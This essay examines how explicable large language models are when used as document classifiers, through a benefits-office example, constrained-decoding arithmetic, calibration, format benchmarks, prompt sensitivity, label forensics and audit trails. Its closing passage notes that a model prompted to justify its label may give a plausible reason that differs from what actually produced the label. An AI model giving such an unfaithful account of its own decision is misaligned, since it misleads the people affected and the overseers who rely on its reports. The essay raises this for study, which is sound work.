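# Explicability of language models used as classifiers: fixed labels, audit trails and documentation as partial remedies

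## Language models as classifiers and what explicability asks of them

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its developers fit it to an enormous body of writing. Most people know these models from chat assistants, but organisations also use them to sort documents. A benefits office or a hospital gives the model a document and a short list of categories (the label set), and the model returns one of them. A language model used this way is a language model classifier.

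Nobody can fully say why a language model used as a classifier returned one category and not another, even when it has only two or three to choose from. The answer may matter a great deal to the people whose applications it sorts. Ethicists call it explicability when a system's purpose, process and decisions are open and, as far as possible, explainable to those affected, and they treat this as a principle that systems should meet. Where an explanation is missing, organisations turn to partial remedies, such as restricting the output to fixed labels, keeping an audit trail (a chronological record of decisions and system changes that an outsider can review), or documenting how the system works. What these remedies can replace depends on which part of the explanation is missing, and identifying that part requires understanding how the model produces a label.

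### From the next token to a label

Imagine a benefits office that wants software to mark every incoming letter "urgent" or "routine". A caseworker opens the urgent letters the same day, and the routine ones wait three weeks. One woman writes that her payments have stopped and her landlord wants the flat back on Friday. She also encloses a form the office had asked for.

The office's software combines the prompt and the letter into a single text, with the prompt first. The prompt contains the standing instructions, which might define "urgent" as a risk of losing housing, food or medicine within two weeks and ask for a one-word answer. A small program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, the model mixes the list at each position with the lists at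 earlier positions, so that "landlord" can affect the list at "Friday", and then transforms the result using its weights, the numbers that training fixed. The last layer produces a list at the last position, called h, which is typically thousands of numbers long. The prompt and the letter can affect the next token only through h.

From h the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may run to 100,000 tokens or more. In the usual design the score s(t) of a token t is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with a separate set of weights for each token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

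P(t) = e^s(t) / (the sum of e^s(v) over all tokens v in the vocabulary)

Suppose that "urgent" gets 0.62 and "routine" 0.31, while the remaining 0.07 lies scattered over tokens such as "This" or "The", with which a longer answer might begin. The software can take the likeliest token, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It can also block every token that cannot lead to a permitted output, a technique called constrained decoding. With only the two labels left, "urgent" has 0.62 out of 0.93, or about two thirds. (If a label spans several tokens, the software multiplies the probabilities of the steps. And many current models first write a passage of reasoning, in which case the label depends on that passage as well as on the letter.)

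For two one-token labels the whole business reduces to one number. Let D be the score of "urgent" minus the score of "routine". Then

P(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

and the likelier label is "urgent" whenever D is above zero.

### A scorecard for comparison

Described this way, the classifier resembles a points-based scorecard, which is a much older tool and easier to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Of its five lines, two add a point each for the number of prior arrests, one adds a point for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A total of 2 corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 22 with that total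 would have scored 1 if released at 30, which corresponds to a risk of 50.0%. A machine learning algorithm chose the lines and the points, but anyone can check the total by hand and see which factors it leaves out.

The percentages on this scorecard fit the formula for the two labels above, with D equal to the total minus one. So the last step of the language model is also a scorecard, since it puts a weighted sum through the same curve. But the weights on Rudin's card multiply arrests and ages, while those in the model multiply the numbers in h, which need not stand for "mentions an eviction" or anything else a caseworker could name. Each of those numbers depends on all the tokens in the prompt and the letter, and on weights in every layer. Training set those weights using text that mostly had nothing to do with benefits. The landlord's deadline may push D up, but so may the spelling, the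 politeness of the closing line, the surname at the bottom, or the prompt mentioning "urgent" first. We have to find out by experiment whether any of them does, because we cannot tell from the weights.

Reducing the possible outputs from 100,000 to two discards the scores of the other tokens but does not change how h is calculated. That calculation can be complex even with only two possible outputs, just as a jury's deliberations can be complex even though it has only a couple of verdicts to choose from.

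The office could use a scorecard instead, but someone would have to turn each letter into yes-or-no lines, such as whether the eviction date is within two weeks and whether payments have stopped. Rudin claims that readable models match complicated ones mainly for structured data, meaning data already laid out in meaningful features, which a letter is not. Her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is somewhat encouraging, though. The material included free-text trouble tickets, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models on features that the team had built up over repeated rounds. Different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. A language model could also fill in the card, with the score then calculated from its entries. How the model filled in the card would still be opaque, but a caseworker could check each line against the letter.

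### A second layer of opacity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose way of turning one into the other is not, at least to the people responsible for it. Rudin says a function can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because it is proprietary. Her example of a proprietary black box is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner released it.

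A language model that the office rents over the internet is a black box on both counts. The office sends text to the provider (the party that supplies the model) and gets text back, but it cannot inspect the weights or the training data. The provider may add its own instructions or filters, and may replace the model without changing the product name. Some providers also withhold the token probabilities, in which case the office, as deployer (the party that uses the system to make decisions), never learns D. It gets only the word "routine" and cannot tell whether another label was almost as probable or far less so.

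Contracts and open publication can reduce the secrecy around a model but not its complexity, so the model remains opaque even to an office that downloads it and runs it on its own computers. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people have access to the operations that lead to an output in deep neural networks generally, but there are too many to survey, and the individual operations do not correspond to anything one could interpret.

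### Where the partial remedies come from

Calls for explicable AI were already common by 2018. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, in a framework for what they called a good AI society, wanted individuals to be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". This demand is difficult to meet because, for some systems, nobody has such an explanation.

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, makes explicability an ethical principle but concedes that explaining a particular output of a black box is not always possible. In those cases, it says, "other explicability measures" may be required, such as traceability and auditability.

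Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model, prompt, settings and people led to a given decision. For the letter, this means that the office can later produce the exact text sent to the model, the model version, the label it returned and the name of the person who acted on that label. Auditability, as the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes it, means that somebody can assess the system's algorithms, data and design processes. The group puts traceability under transparency and auditability under accountability, two of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The transparency requirement also calls for people to be informed of a system's capabilities and limitations, which is roughly the purpose of documentation. Fixed labels come from engineering practice, not from the group's guidelines.

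The word "other" in that phrase classes a log file as a kind of explicability, alongside explanation, which suggests that a log can substitute for an explanation. Sometimes it can, depending on what the person asking wants to know.

### Four questions about one letter

Suppose the model marks the woman's letter "routine", and she loses her flat before a caseworker opens it. She, her lawyer and the office's director may all ask for "an explanation", which could mean any of four things.

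- What happened? A good record settles this: the letter arrived on Monday, this prompt and this model version returned "routine" at 10.14, and nobody looked again.
- Why did the model return that label? Here one needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the output, as opposed to one that merely sounds plausible.
- Was the label right? One reads the letter against the office's own definition of "urgent". For letters in bulk, one compares the model's labels with those of careful human readers.
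- Who answers for it? This asks for an identifiable party who must justify the label to someone with the power to correct it or to impose a sanction.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The office may have a flawless record of the morning and still not know why the score came out as it did. Researchers might establish that the sentence about the enclosed form pushed D below zero, but the office would still have nobody responsible for catching the mistake. A system can also be right for a bad reason. Rudin describes a neural network that analysed X-ray images and had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. Such a network may do well in tests and then fail in a hospital with different machines, and anyone who checked only whether its answers were right would not discover the problem until then.

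Traceability shows what happened and helps establish who is accountable, since it is hard to hold a person to account for a step that nobody recorded. Auditability helps an outsider check whether the labels are right. Neither gives the reason for a label, so anyone who wants records and tests to stand in for explanation has to argue that people can do without that reason.

### Whether records and testing can stand in for explanation

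Rudin argues that people should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions, even with a second, simpler model to explain them. She argues that the explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanatory model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even when the two models agree, they may rely on different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce a risk tool's predictions quite well with a rule about race, even if the tool itself never used race. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, likewise report the criticism that such methods merely supply rationalisations after the fact.

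She proposes instead to use models that people can read. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. She suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, and a milder one that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

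Rudin's criticism of second-hand explanations applies to the benefits letter almost unchanged. A language model can write a justification for its own label. This is not quite the second model that Rudin had in mind, but the justification can likewise differ from the computation that produced the label. Her claim about accuracy applies less well, because it rests on structured data and on her own experience in fields like criminal justice and energy. For free text, the claim is a hypothesis that the office could test. The milder rule would require the office to test it, which seems a small burden.

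Those who put reliability first deny that anybody needs the explanation. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used effective treatments without a theory of why they work. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, London calls it "unwarranted" to put explainability above accuracy where knowledge of the underlying causes is lacking, since patients would then suffer from missed diagnoses and needless tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the position an epistemological basis in 2021. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher may justifiably believe the output of an opaque system if a reliable process produced it. Besides a good test score, the indicators of reliability include how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and what experts know about the subject. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces could score well on a test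 set and still not count as reliable, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

Peters (2024) makes a companion argument from the opacity of people in *Living with Uncertainty*. One worry about AI in science is that no one can guarantee that a classifier processed all the relevant features of its input and only those. Peters replies that no one can guarantee this for a human scientist either, since irrelevant features can unconsciously sway human classifications, yet people have rational grounds for trusting human classifiers. Similarly, a clerk who sorts letters may give a reason for labelling one "routine" without knowing that the handwriting put her off.

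Discrimination seems to be the hard case for this side, because a biased system can be accurate on average. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that one can find bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed across groups, without looking inside the model. The office could check whether letters with foreign surnames end up in the slow pile more often than letters with the same content and other names. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that the explanations people want from automated systems are hard or even impossible to extract, and it also recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

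This is a strong case, and the best reply accepts its premise that outcomes are what count. Buijsman observes that an AI system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision, because in high-risk settings a person usually makes that decision. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time and could change their answers. They scored 53.9%, against 55.5% for people without the system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. Too much trust can also do damage. In a study of 181 professional recruiters by Dell'Acqua (2022), those given an 85% accurate system did worse, and put in less effort, than those given a 75% accurate one. The experiments show that a model's test score does not predict how well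 the people using it will perform, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman grants that current explanations typically fall short of what his argument needs.

The letter raises a further difficulty for the reliability side, since demonstrating reliability requires an agreed standard, which somebody has to write. London's examples come from medicine, where a later test or the course of the disease often shows whether a diagnosis was correct. Whether a letter is "urgent" depends partly on the office's policy, and two conscientious caseworkers may disagree about one that mentions a landlord but no date. The analogy with the clerk also fails at the fourth question. Her mind may be as opaque as the model, but she can be made to stand by the reason she gave and can lose her job over it. With the model, the office has to decide in advance who will be accountable in that way.

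Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against both camps that the requirement of explicability should apply to particular decisions rather than to AI in general. We ask people to explain particular decisions because of the harm those decisions can do, and we don't ask them to explain everything they decide. In his view, requiring all AI to be explicable would rule out many harmless and useful systems for no gain. The catch concerns the decisions that do need explaining. An explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for that decision, but an organisation that has a list of them can program them directly and doesn't need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, such as refusing a loan.

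The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the catch is less so, at least for text. An office may know that imminent homelessness is an acceptable ground for "urgent" and still be unable to write a rule that recognises it in the many ways people describe it. A reviewer can also often use an explanation with only a list of unacceptable grounds. The reviewer doesn't need a complete theory of urgency to object that a surname changed the label, and a list of unacceptable grounds is not enough to write a conventional program that assigns the labels.

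Buijsman ends up close to the persuasive half. He argues that the final decision must be explainable, and that an opaque system may support it as long as a human can explain the decision without reference to the system. In the benefits office, the caseworker who rules on the woman's payments can do this with reasons from her file, because the label only set the order in which staff read the letters. But the label put her letter in the routine pile, which waits three weeks, and her landlord wanted the flat on Friday. For her home, the label was the final decision, and no caseworker has a reason of their own to give for it.

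## Formal analysis and benchmark tests of fixed label sets

The benefits office can ensure that only the words "urgent" and "routine" reach its case system. The four common ways to do this differ in what happens to anything else the model might have written.

The simplest way to get a fixed label is to ask for it, for example by ending the prompt with "answer with one word, urgent or routine", but nothing forces the model to comply. Larger models comply more reliably than small ones, though compliance can depend on minor details. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked several models of the time to answer in set formats and counted the replies that a program could not read. One task was to choose among 49 diseases for a described patient. With Claude 3 Haiku, 0.09% of replies were unreadable in JSON, a format of named fields inside brackets, compared with 86.66% in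 YAML, which holds the same fields but arranges them by line and indentation.

The office can also check the reply afterwards with a small program that searches for a permitted label and, if there is none, runs the model again or passes the letter to a person. The result then depends partly on how strict the program is. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt took replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded for a puzzle about the last letters of four names and scored them in three ways. A strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, a second language model that read the replies gave 57%, and a looser set of patterns gave 61%. The strict pattern had rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R" because of the stray space.

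A third way is to score the labels without generating any text. The software appends "urgent" to the prompt and letter, reads the model's probability for that continuation, does the same for "routine", and selects the label with the higher probability. This works only if the provider discloses token probabilities.

The last is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that cannot lead to a permitted output. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure. At each step, a parser takes the rules for permitted outputs (the grammar) and the text generated so far, and returns the tokens that may come next. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and picks a token. This requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, which services such as OpenAI's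 did not expose in 2023. Providers now do the blocking themselves, so an office can use constrained decoding without seeing the probabilities.

### What rescaling hides

If each label is a single token, there is only one step, and the reported probability of a label is

p(label) / (the sum of p over all permitted labels)

Suppose the office uses the same software to sort housing claims into "eligible" and "ineligible". For one claim, the model gives "eligible" a probability of 0.06 and "ineligible" 0.03. The remaining 0.91 is spread over other tokens. After those tokens are blocked, "eligible" has 0.06 out of 0.09, or 67%, and "ineligible" has 33%.

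The woman's letter about her landlord also came out at 67%, but the two labels had probabilities of 0.62 and 0.31 before rescaling. The office therefore sees the same 67% in both cases, although the labels covered 93% of the model's probability for her letter and 9% in the other case. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write Z for this sum of the permitted probabilities before rescaling. Z takes no extra computation, but it can't be recovered from a log that contains only the label and the 67%.

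A low Z can occur even when nothing is wrong with the claim. The missing 0.91 of probability may be on "The", as the harmless start of "The applicant appears to be eligible". It would be a concern if it were on "I", as the start of "I cannot tell without the tenancy agreement". The office can check by letting the model answer the same claim freely a few times and reading the answers.

Rescaling preserves the ratio between the probabilities of permitted labels. "Eligible" was twice as probable as "ineligible" before the blocking and still is afterwards. *AdapTrack* (2025) takes this as the goal for any constraint, so that any two permitted outputs keep the model's original probability ratio. With single-token labels, constrained decoding meets this goal exactly, and the score difference D from section one does not change.

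The 67% can be read as the chance that the label is right only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its reported confidence matches how often it is correct. The office has to check this. It could collect a few hundred claims that came out between 60% and 70%, have careful readers decide them, and see whether about two thirds of the labels are correct. Rescaling gives some reason to expect poor calibration, because it can only raise the figure for a permitted label, and does so most when Z is small. Claims with a low Z should therefore have their own calibration check, since a good result across all claims could hide a bad one for them.

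### How blocking can reverse a decision

Labels of more than one token create a different problem. Suppose the labels are "Approve" and "Reject", and the model's vocabulary has "Approve" as one token but splits "Reject" into "Re" and "ject". For one application, the model gives "Approve" 0.30 and "Re" 0.50. But after "Re" it gives "ject" only 0.10, and the remaining 0.90 goes to "quest more information". Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.05 for "Reject" and 0.45 for "Request more information".

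There are two ways to confine this model to the two labels. Conditioning keeps the probabilities of the two complete labels and rescales them, so "Approve" gets 0.30 out of 0.35, or 86%. Token-by-token blocking permits both "Approve" and "Re" at the first step, since either can still lead to a label, and they get 0.30 and 0.50 out of 0.80, or 37.5% and 62.5%. At the second step it permits only "ject" after "Re", so "ject" gets 100%.

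| Output | Model left alone | Conditioned on two labels | Blocked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 30% | 86% | 37.5% |
| Reject | 5% | 14% | 62.5% |
| Request more information | 45% | – | – |
| Anything else | 20% | – | – |

The applicant is refused because "Reject" happens to begin the same way as a phrase to which the model assigned a much higher probability. Software that picks the most likely token at each step, a common setting, would refuse this applicant every time.

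*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the procedure can fix the beginning of an output even if the most probable continuations are forbidden, which makes improbable outputs more likely. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated this with Mixtral, an open model. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it gave about 90% of the time. Then they imposed a rule that permitted every five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The proportion ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model began with a 0 about half the time, and then it had to produce 00000, which it would almost never have produced without the rule. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, apply the same rule to a simpler case, in which all 32 five-digit strings are equally probable. Each of the 17 permitted strings should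 then have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The correction that Park and colleagues propose is to weight each permitted token by what is likely to happen after it. They call the weight expected future grammaticality, c, which is the probability that the model, left alone from that point, would finish with a permitted output. The next token should then have a probability proportional to

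P(token) × c(the text so far, with the token added)

For the application, c is 1 after "Approve" and 0.10 after "Re". The products are 0.30 and 0.05, which restores the 86%. Ordinary constrained decoding in effect sets c to 1 for every token that could lead to a permitted output, however unlikely it is to do so.

Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, and program code or long structured text has far too many. Park and colleagues therefore estimate it by repeated sampling. Their algorithm starts with c equal to 1 everywhere. After each sample it goes back along the path, records how much probability the blocked tokens had held, and lowers c accordingly. In the example, a single draw of "Reject" would be enough, because it would show that 0.90 of the probability after "Re" was forbidden. The algorithm is slow with richer grammars. According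 to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the experiments by Park and colleagues showed that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model for each grammar to predict c from information that the blocking software already keeps. They report that, compared with plain blocking, this brought the output probabilities four to five times closer to the right ones, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) still describes the exact calculation as generally impractical.

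Most of this difficulty disappears for a classifier, because a label set has only two or ten members. The software can use the scoring method described above, multiplying out the probability of each complete label and comparing the results. The calculation should include the token that ends the answer, or the score for "Approve" will also include the probability of "Approve only if the landlord agrees". The office can therefore avoid the reversal wherever it has access to the probabilities. Where the provider does the blocking out of sight, the office can at least choose labels that are single tokens or that begin differently.

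For the same reason, a label's name can affect the result regardless of its meaning. If the office had called the second label "Decline", and the model had given that word the same probability of 0.05 as a single token, blocking would have approved the application with a probability of 86%. Spacing and spelling can also affect the result. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may divide a word differently from the grammar, so that blocking forces the model to produce an unusual sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly lower accuracy.

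### A label for cases that fit no label

Nguyen and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict the example. Provided that the correct answer is among the permitted ones, and that the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same, constrained decoding cannot make a correct answer less probable. The proof is short. Blocking divides the probability of the correct answer by the permitted share at each step along its path, and since no share exceeds one, the result is at least as large as before:

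P(correct, with blocking) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …) ≥ P(correct)

In the example, the permitted share is 0.80 at the first step and, after "Re", 0.10 at the second. If the application deserves approval, blocking raises the probability of a correct result from 0.30 to 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, as the theorem requires. But it also raises the probability of a wrongful refusal from 0.05 to 0.05/0.08 = 0.625. The theorem compares blocking with a model left alone, where "Request more information" counts as a failure like any other. That comparison is sensible for an engineer who needs readable output, but a request for more information harms the applicant much less than a refusal.

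If the correct answer is that an application file is incomplete, and no permitted label covers that case, accuracy on such files is zero whatever the model does. A prompt that demands a yes or a no, like one used to sort American research grants, creates this problem.

Adding a label such as "unclear, send to a person" lifts the restriction. Suppose the office makes "Request more information" a third permitted output. The three labels then have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.45, which total 0.80, so conditioning on them gives 37.5%, 6.25% and 56.25%. Blocking token by token now gives the same figures, because every continuation the model might write after "Re" is permitted. In this example, the distortion came from the missing option, so adding that option removes it.

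Adding "unclear" to the permitted labels captures only the probability that the model gives to that word. In the housing claim, 0.91 of the probability lay outside the two permitted labels, but if "unclear" receives only 0.02, "eligible" still wins with 55%. The office would have to describe the new label in the prompt, which changes the model's calculation and therefore the balance between the other two labels. It would then need a set of files that really are unclear to test whether the model uses the label for those and not for others.

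The office's software can also decide when to abstain, for example by sending a file to a person whenever Z is below a half or the two leading labels are close together. This doesn't require the model to produce any particular word, but somebody must choose and test the thresholds. With either method, the error rate on the files the system decided means little without the proportion it passed on, because a system that decides only the easiest tenth of its files will look very accurate.

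### Tests of accuracy under a fixed format

In 2024, Tam and colleagues started a debate about whether restricting a model's output makes it perform worse. They gave five models the same tasks under several degrees of restriction, from free prose to JSON mode, a provider's setting that keeps the output in JSON. The restricted models generally did worse on arithmetic and symbol puzzles. Part of the reason was the order of the output fields. On the puzzle about last letters, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before doing any reasoning.

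On the four classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as free prose and sometimes better, with a marked gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the 49-disease task. Tam and colleagues suggested that restricting the possible answers reduced errors in choosing among them.

Kurt replied for .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding and so had an interest in the outcome. He mainly objected that the restricted and unrestricted models had received different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or name a tool. When he reran the three reasoning tasks with better prompts on Llama 3 8B, one of the models, the restricted version scored slightly higher on each, for instance 77% against 73% on the last-letter task. The personal blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* calls his rebuttal "very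 compelling", though its title suggests that the author did not accept the general conclusion.

Later work has mostly supported Kurt on the role of the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two possible causes by giving models the same format request with and without blocking. It tested six open models on three reasoning benchmarks in four formats, a total of 72 combinations. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present when the prompt merely requested the format, and in the other 3 it appeared only with blocking. Most of the newer commercial models lost little or nothing. GPT-5.4 nano was an exception. With blocking, it gained 2.2 points on competition mathematics in JSON but lost 59.4 in XML, which also uses labelled fields. The fault seems specific to that product's implementation,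 but an office renting the product would have no way to predict it.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with eleven open models. In one test, they held the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and varied only whether the software blocked tokens while a model extracted the final answer. Blocking improved accuracy for all six models in the comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 points, although for some models the scores varied by more than that between prompts. They also distinguish constraints on format from constraints on which answers are valid, which include fixed label sets, and find the most consistent gains from the latter.

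The evidence is less favourable for small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than three billion weights may use much of its capacity to get the format right, and warns of "wrong answer, valid schema" results. In a small experiment on self-correction, *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 50% to 38% under constraints. Twenty-three answers went from right to wrong and eleven from wrong to right, a difference that is suggestive but could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

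Nearly all of these tests use mathematics and logic puzzles, where a model benefits from writing out its reasoning. Sorting letters may need less of that. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the task closest to classification is a set of science questions with four options, and only 7 of 48 comparisons on it showed a significant effect. A fixed label set usually seems to do little harm to accuracy, and may help, so long as the model can reason before it has to give the label. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this within a single reply, in which the model writes freely and the blocking begins only after it produces a certain token.

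*The Format Tax* reports that when a model had answered a question correctly in free prose, it answered the same question incorrectly in a fixed format about a quarter of the time (24.1% without blocking and 25.9% with it). Average accuracy fell by much less, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but an office that changes its output format and finds its accuracy unchanged cannot infer that each applicant would still get the same label.

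### The choice of model and prompt

Even when the labels are fixed, the office still chooses the model and the wording of the prompt, and these choices can considerably change which labels the model assigns. Tam and colleagues included one classification task, about stereotypes in a paragraph of text, because earlier researchers had found that the formatting of the prompt could change performance on it by up to 56%.

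The largest study of how such choices affect conclusions comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label speeches, posts and survey answers and then analyse the labels statistically. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels from 21 published datasets. They ran 18 models with several prompts for each task, collected 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with the model's. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

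In the study, a conclusion counts as wrong if the model's labels show a difference where the human labels show none, miss one that the human labels show, or reverse its direction. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, the rates of these errors were 26%, 32% and 4%. The first is a share of the hypotheses with no real difference, and the other two are shares of those with one. The overall risk gives the two groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three rates, or 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% from random labels. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and better ones may well have a lower risk, but increasing model size was already bringing diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion weights lowered the risk for the Llama models by only five percentage points.

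On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an accuracy score of 93%, yet half of the resulting conclusions were wrong. In an invented example, a classifier labels 5,000 letters from tenants and 5,000 from homeowners, and 500 letters in each group are urgent. It misses 25 of the tenants' urgent letters and 125 of the homeowners' but makes no other mistakes, so it labels 98.5% of the letters correctly. But it reports 475 urgent letters from tenants and 375 from homeowners, a difference that would be highly significant on a standard test. This false difference arises because more of the errors fall in one group, which overall accuracy does not measure. For several models and tasks, Baumann and colleagues found more wrong conclusions than randomly scattered errors would have caused at the same accuracy.

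Someone who wants a particular result can also search for it by trying different combinations of model and prompt, each of which would look reasonable on its own. At least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the difference in 68.3% of the cases where there was a real one.

Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. However, their analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation, and the only prompt features it included were whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether it was brief or detailed. It did not include the particular wording, and they note that small reformulations can drastically change a model's output. The finding is a good reason to doubt that adding examples or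 detail to a prompt will make a classifier safe, but it gives no reason to think that a model will give the same letter the same label when the prompt is paraphrased.

The office can easily test this itself by rerunning a few hundred old letters with the labels in the opposite order, then with "standard" in place of "routine", then with the instructions paraphrased, and counting how many labels change each time. Whenever a label changes, the sender's wait depends on a detail of the prompt that no one meant as policy. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report all the combinations they tried, which would be good practice for an office as well.

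### What a label's name covers

Even a label that survives all these changes may not mean what its name suggests, because in practice it stands for whatever inputs the classifier assigns to it. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to recover that meaning using only the labels that a classifier returns.

The method begins with words from WordNet, a large dictionary of related concepts. A language model writes a sentence for each word, the classifier labels the sentence, and the researchers group the sentences by label. They then generate many variations on each sentence to see how far they can alter it before the label changes, and keep the sentences that are typical of their label and hold it through many alterations. A language model then proposes short descriptions of what the sentences under a label have in common, and a separate model checks how many of the sentences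 imply each description.

Du and colleagues applied this method to five small classifiers. For one that detects emotions, the recovered descriptions nearly match the label names: "joy" came out as joy and cheerfulness, and "fear" as fear and danger. The results for a spam filter were odder, with the label for legitimate mail described as brightness and cleanliness, and the label for spam as irrationality and trustlessness. In a classifier meant to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its rules, the label for a jailbreak came out as "fulfillment, prerequisites". They also examined an undocumented classifier from a public repository, with labels called 0 and 1, and inferred that it sorted text into negative and positive.

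It is hard to say how much this proves about the spam filter. A classifier has to give every input a label, including sentences that are nothing like an email. "Not spam" is a reasonable label for cheerful sentences about sunlight, so the strange description may come from the questions and not from anything the filter learned about mail. The safer conclusion is that a label's name is a testable claim about the classifier.

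The five classifiers learned their labels from examples, and the names were only tags that a developer attached. The office's system is a prompted language model that has seen the word "urgent" in many other texts, so the name itself has some influence on which letters receive the label. The likely mismatch is between the ordinary sense of the word and the office's own. Whatever definition the prompt gives, the model may respond to capital letters, exclamation marks or the phrase "as soon as possible", and miss a tenant who calmly mentions Friday in the fourth paragraph. If the office read a hundred letters from each pile, ignoring the labels, and wrote down what each pile had in common, it would be doing by hand roughly what Du and colleagues automate.

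### What fixed labels make countable

None of this gives the woman a reason for the label on her letter. Fixed labels have other uses, some of them considerable.

The most obvious advantage of fixed labels is that software can read an output such as "urgent" or "routine" without anyone having to interpret it. When a model writes a paragraph of advice on each letter, someone has to interpret it, and Kurt's three scorings showed that the interpretation can affect the results more than the change of model being tested.

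The office can then count errors. If caseworkers judge 1,000 letters without seeing the model's labels, each letter falls into one of four groups: urgent and marked urgent, urgent and marked routine, routine and marked urgent, or routine and marked routine. People can lose their homes because of errors in the second group. The office can measure the size of that group, track it from month to month, and compare it before and after a change of model. Free-text assessments would not allow such definite measurements.

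The labels can also be used to compare groups of people, but a difference between groups may come from the classifier rather than the letters. In the example of tenants and homeowners, the labels alone give 475 and 375 urgent letters. These counts accurately describe how the office sorted the letters, but not how many were actually urgent. Finding out whether the letters or the classifier caused the difference requires human readers, though they can read just a sample. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels used alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when the researchers added uncorrected model labels. However, a sample that small will miss many real differences. The surname check from section one needs no human readers, because the letters it compares are identical except for the surname.

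If the office also has the label probabilities, it can choose which kind of error to reduce. The default rule picks the more probable label, which treats a missed eviction and a wasted half hour of a caseworker's time as equally bad. The office could instead mark a letter urgent whenever the probability of "urgent" is at least 20%, and use the 1,000 letters to estimate how many more letters caseworkers would have to open each day and how many evictions they would catch. A caseworker would then open a letter with a 40% probability of "urgent" the same day, whereas the default rule would put it in the three-week pile.

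## Controlled experiments on the reasons models give for a label

If the office wants to send the woman a reason along with the label, it can prompt the model to write one. The model might write that her letter encloses a form the office had requested, and that caseworkers handle such forms in date order. The model may have chosen the label for a different reason, even though this one sounds sensible and refers to something in the letter.

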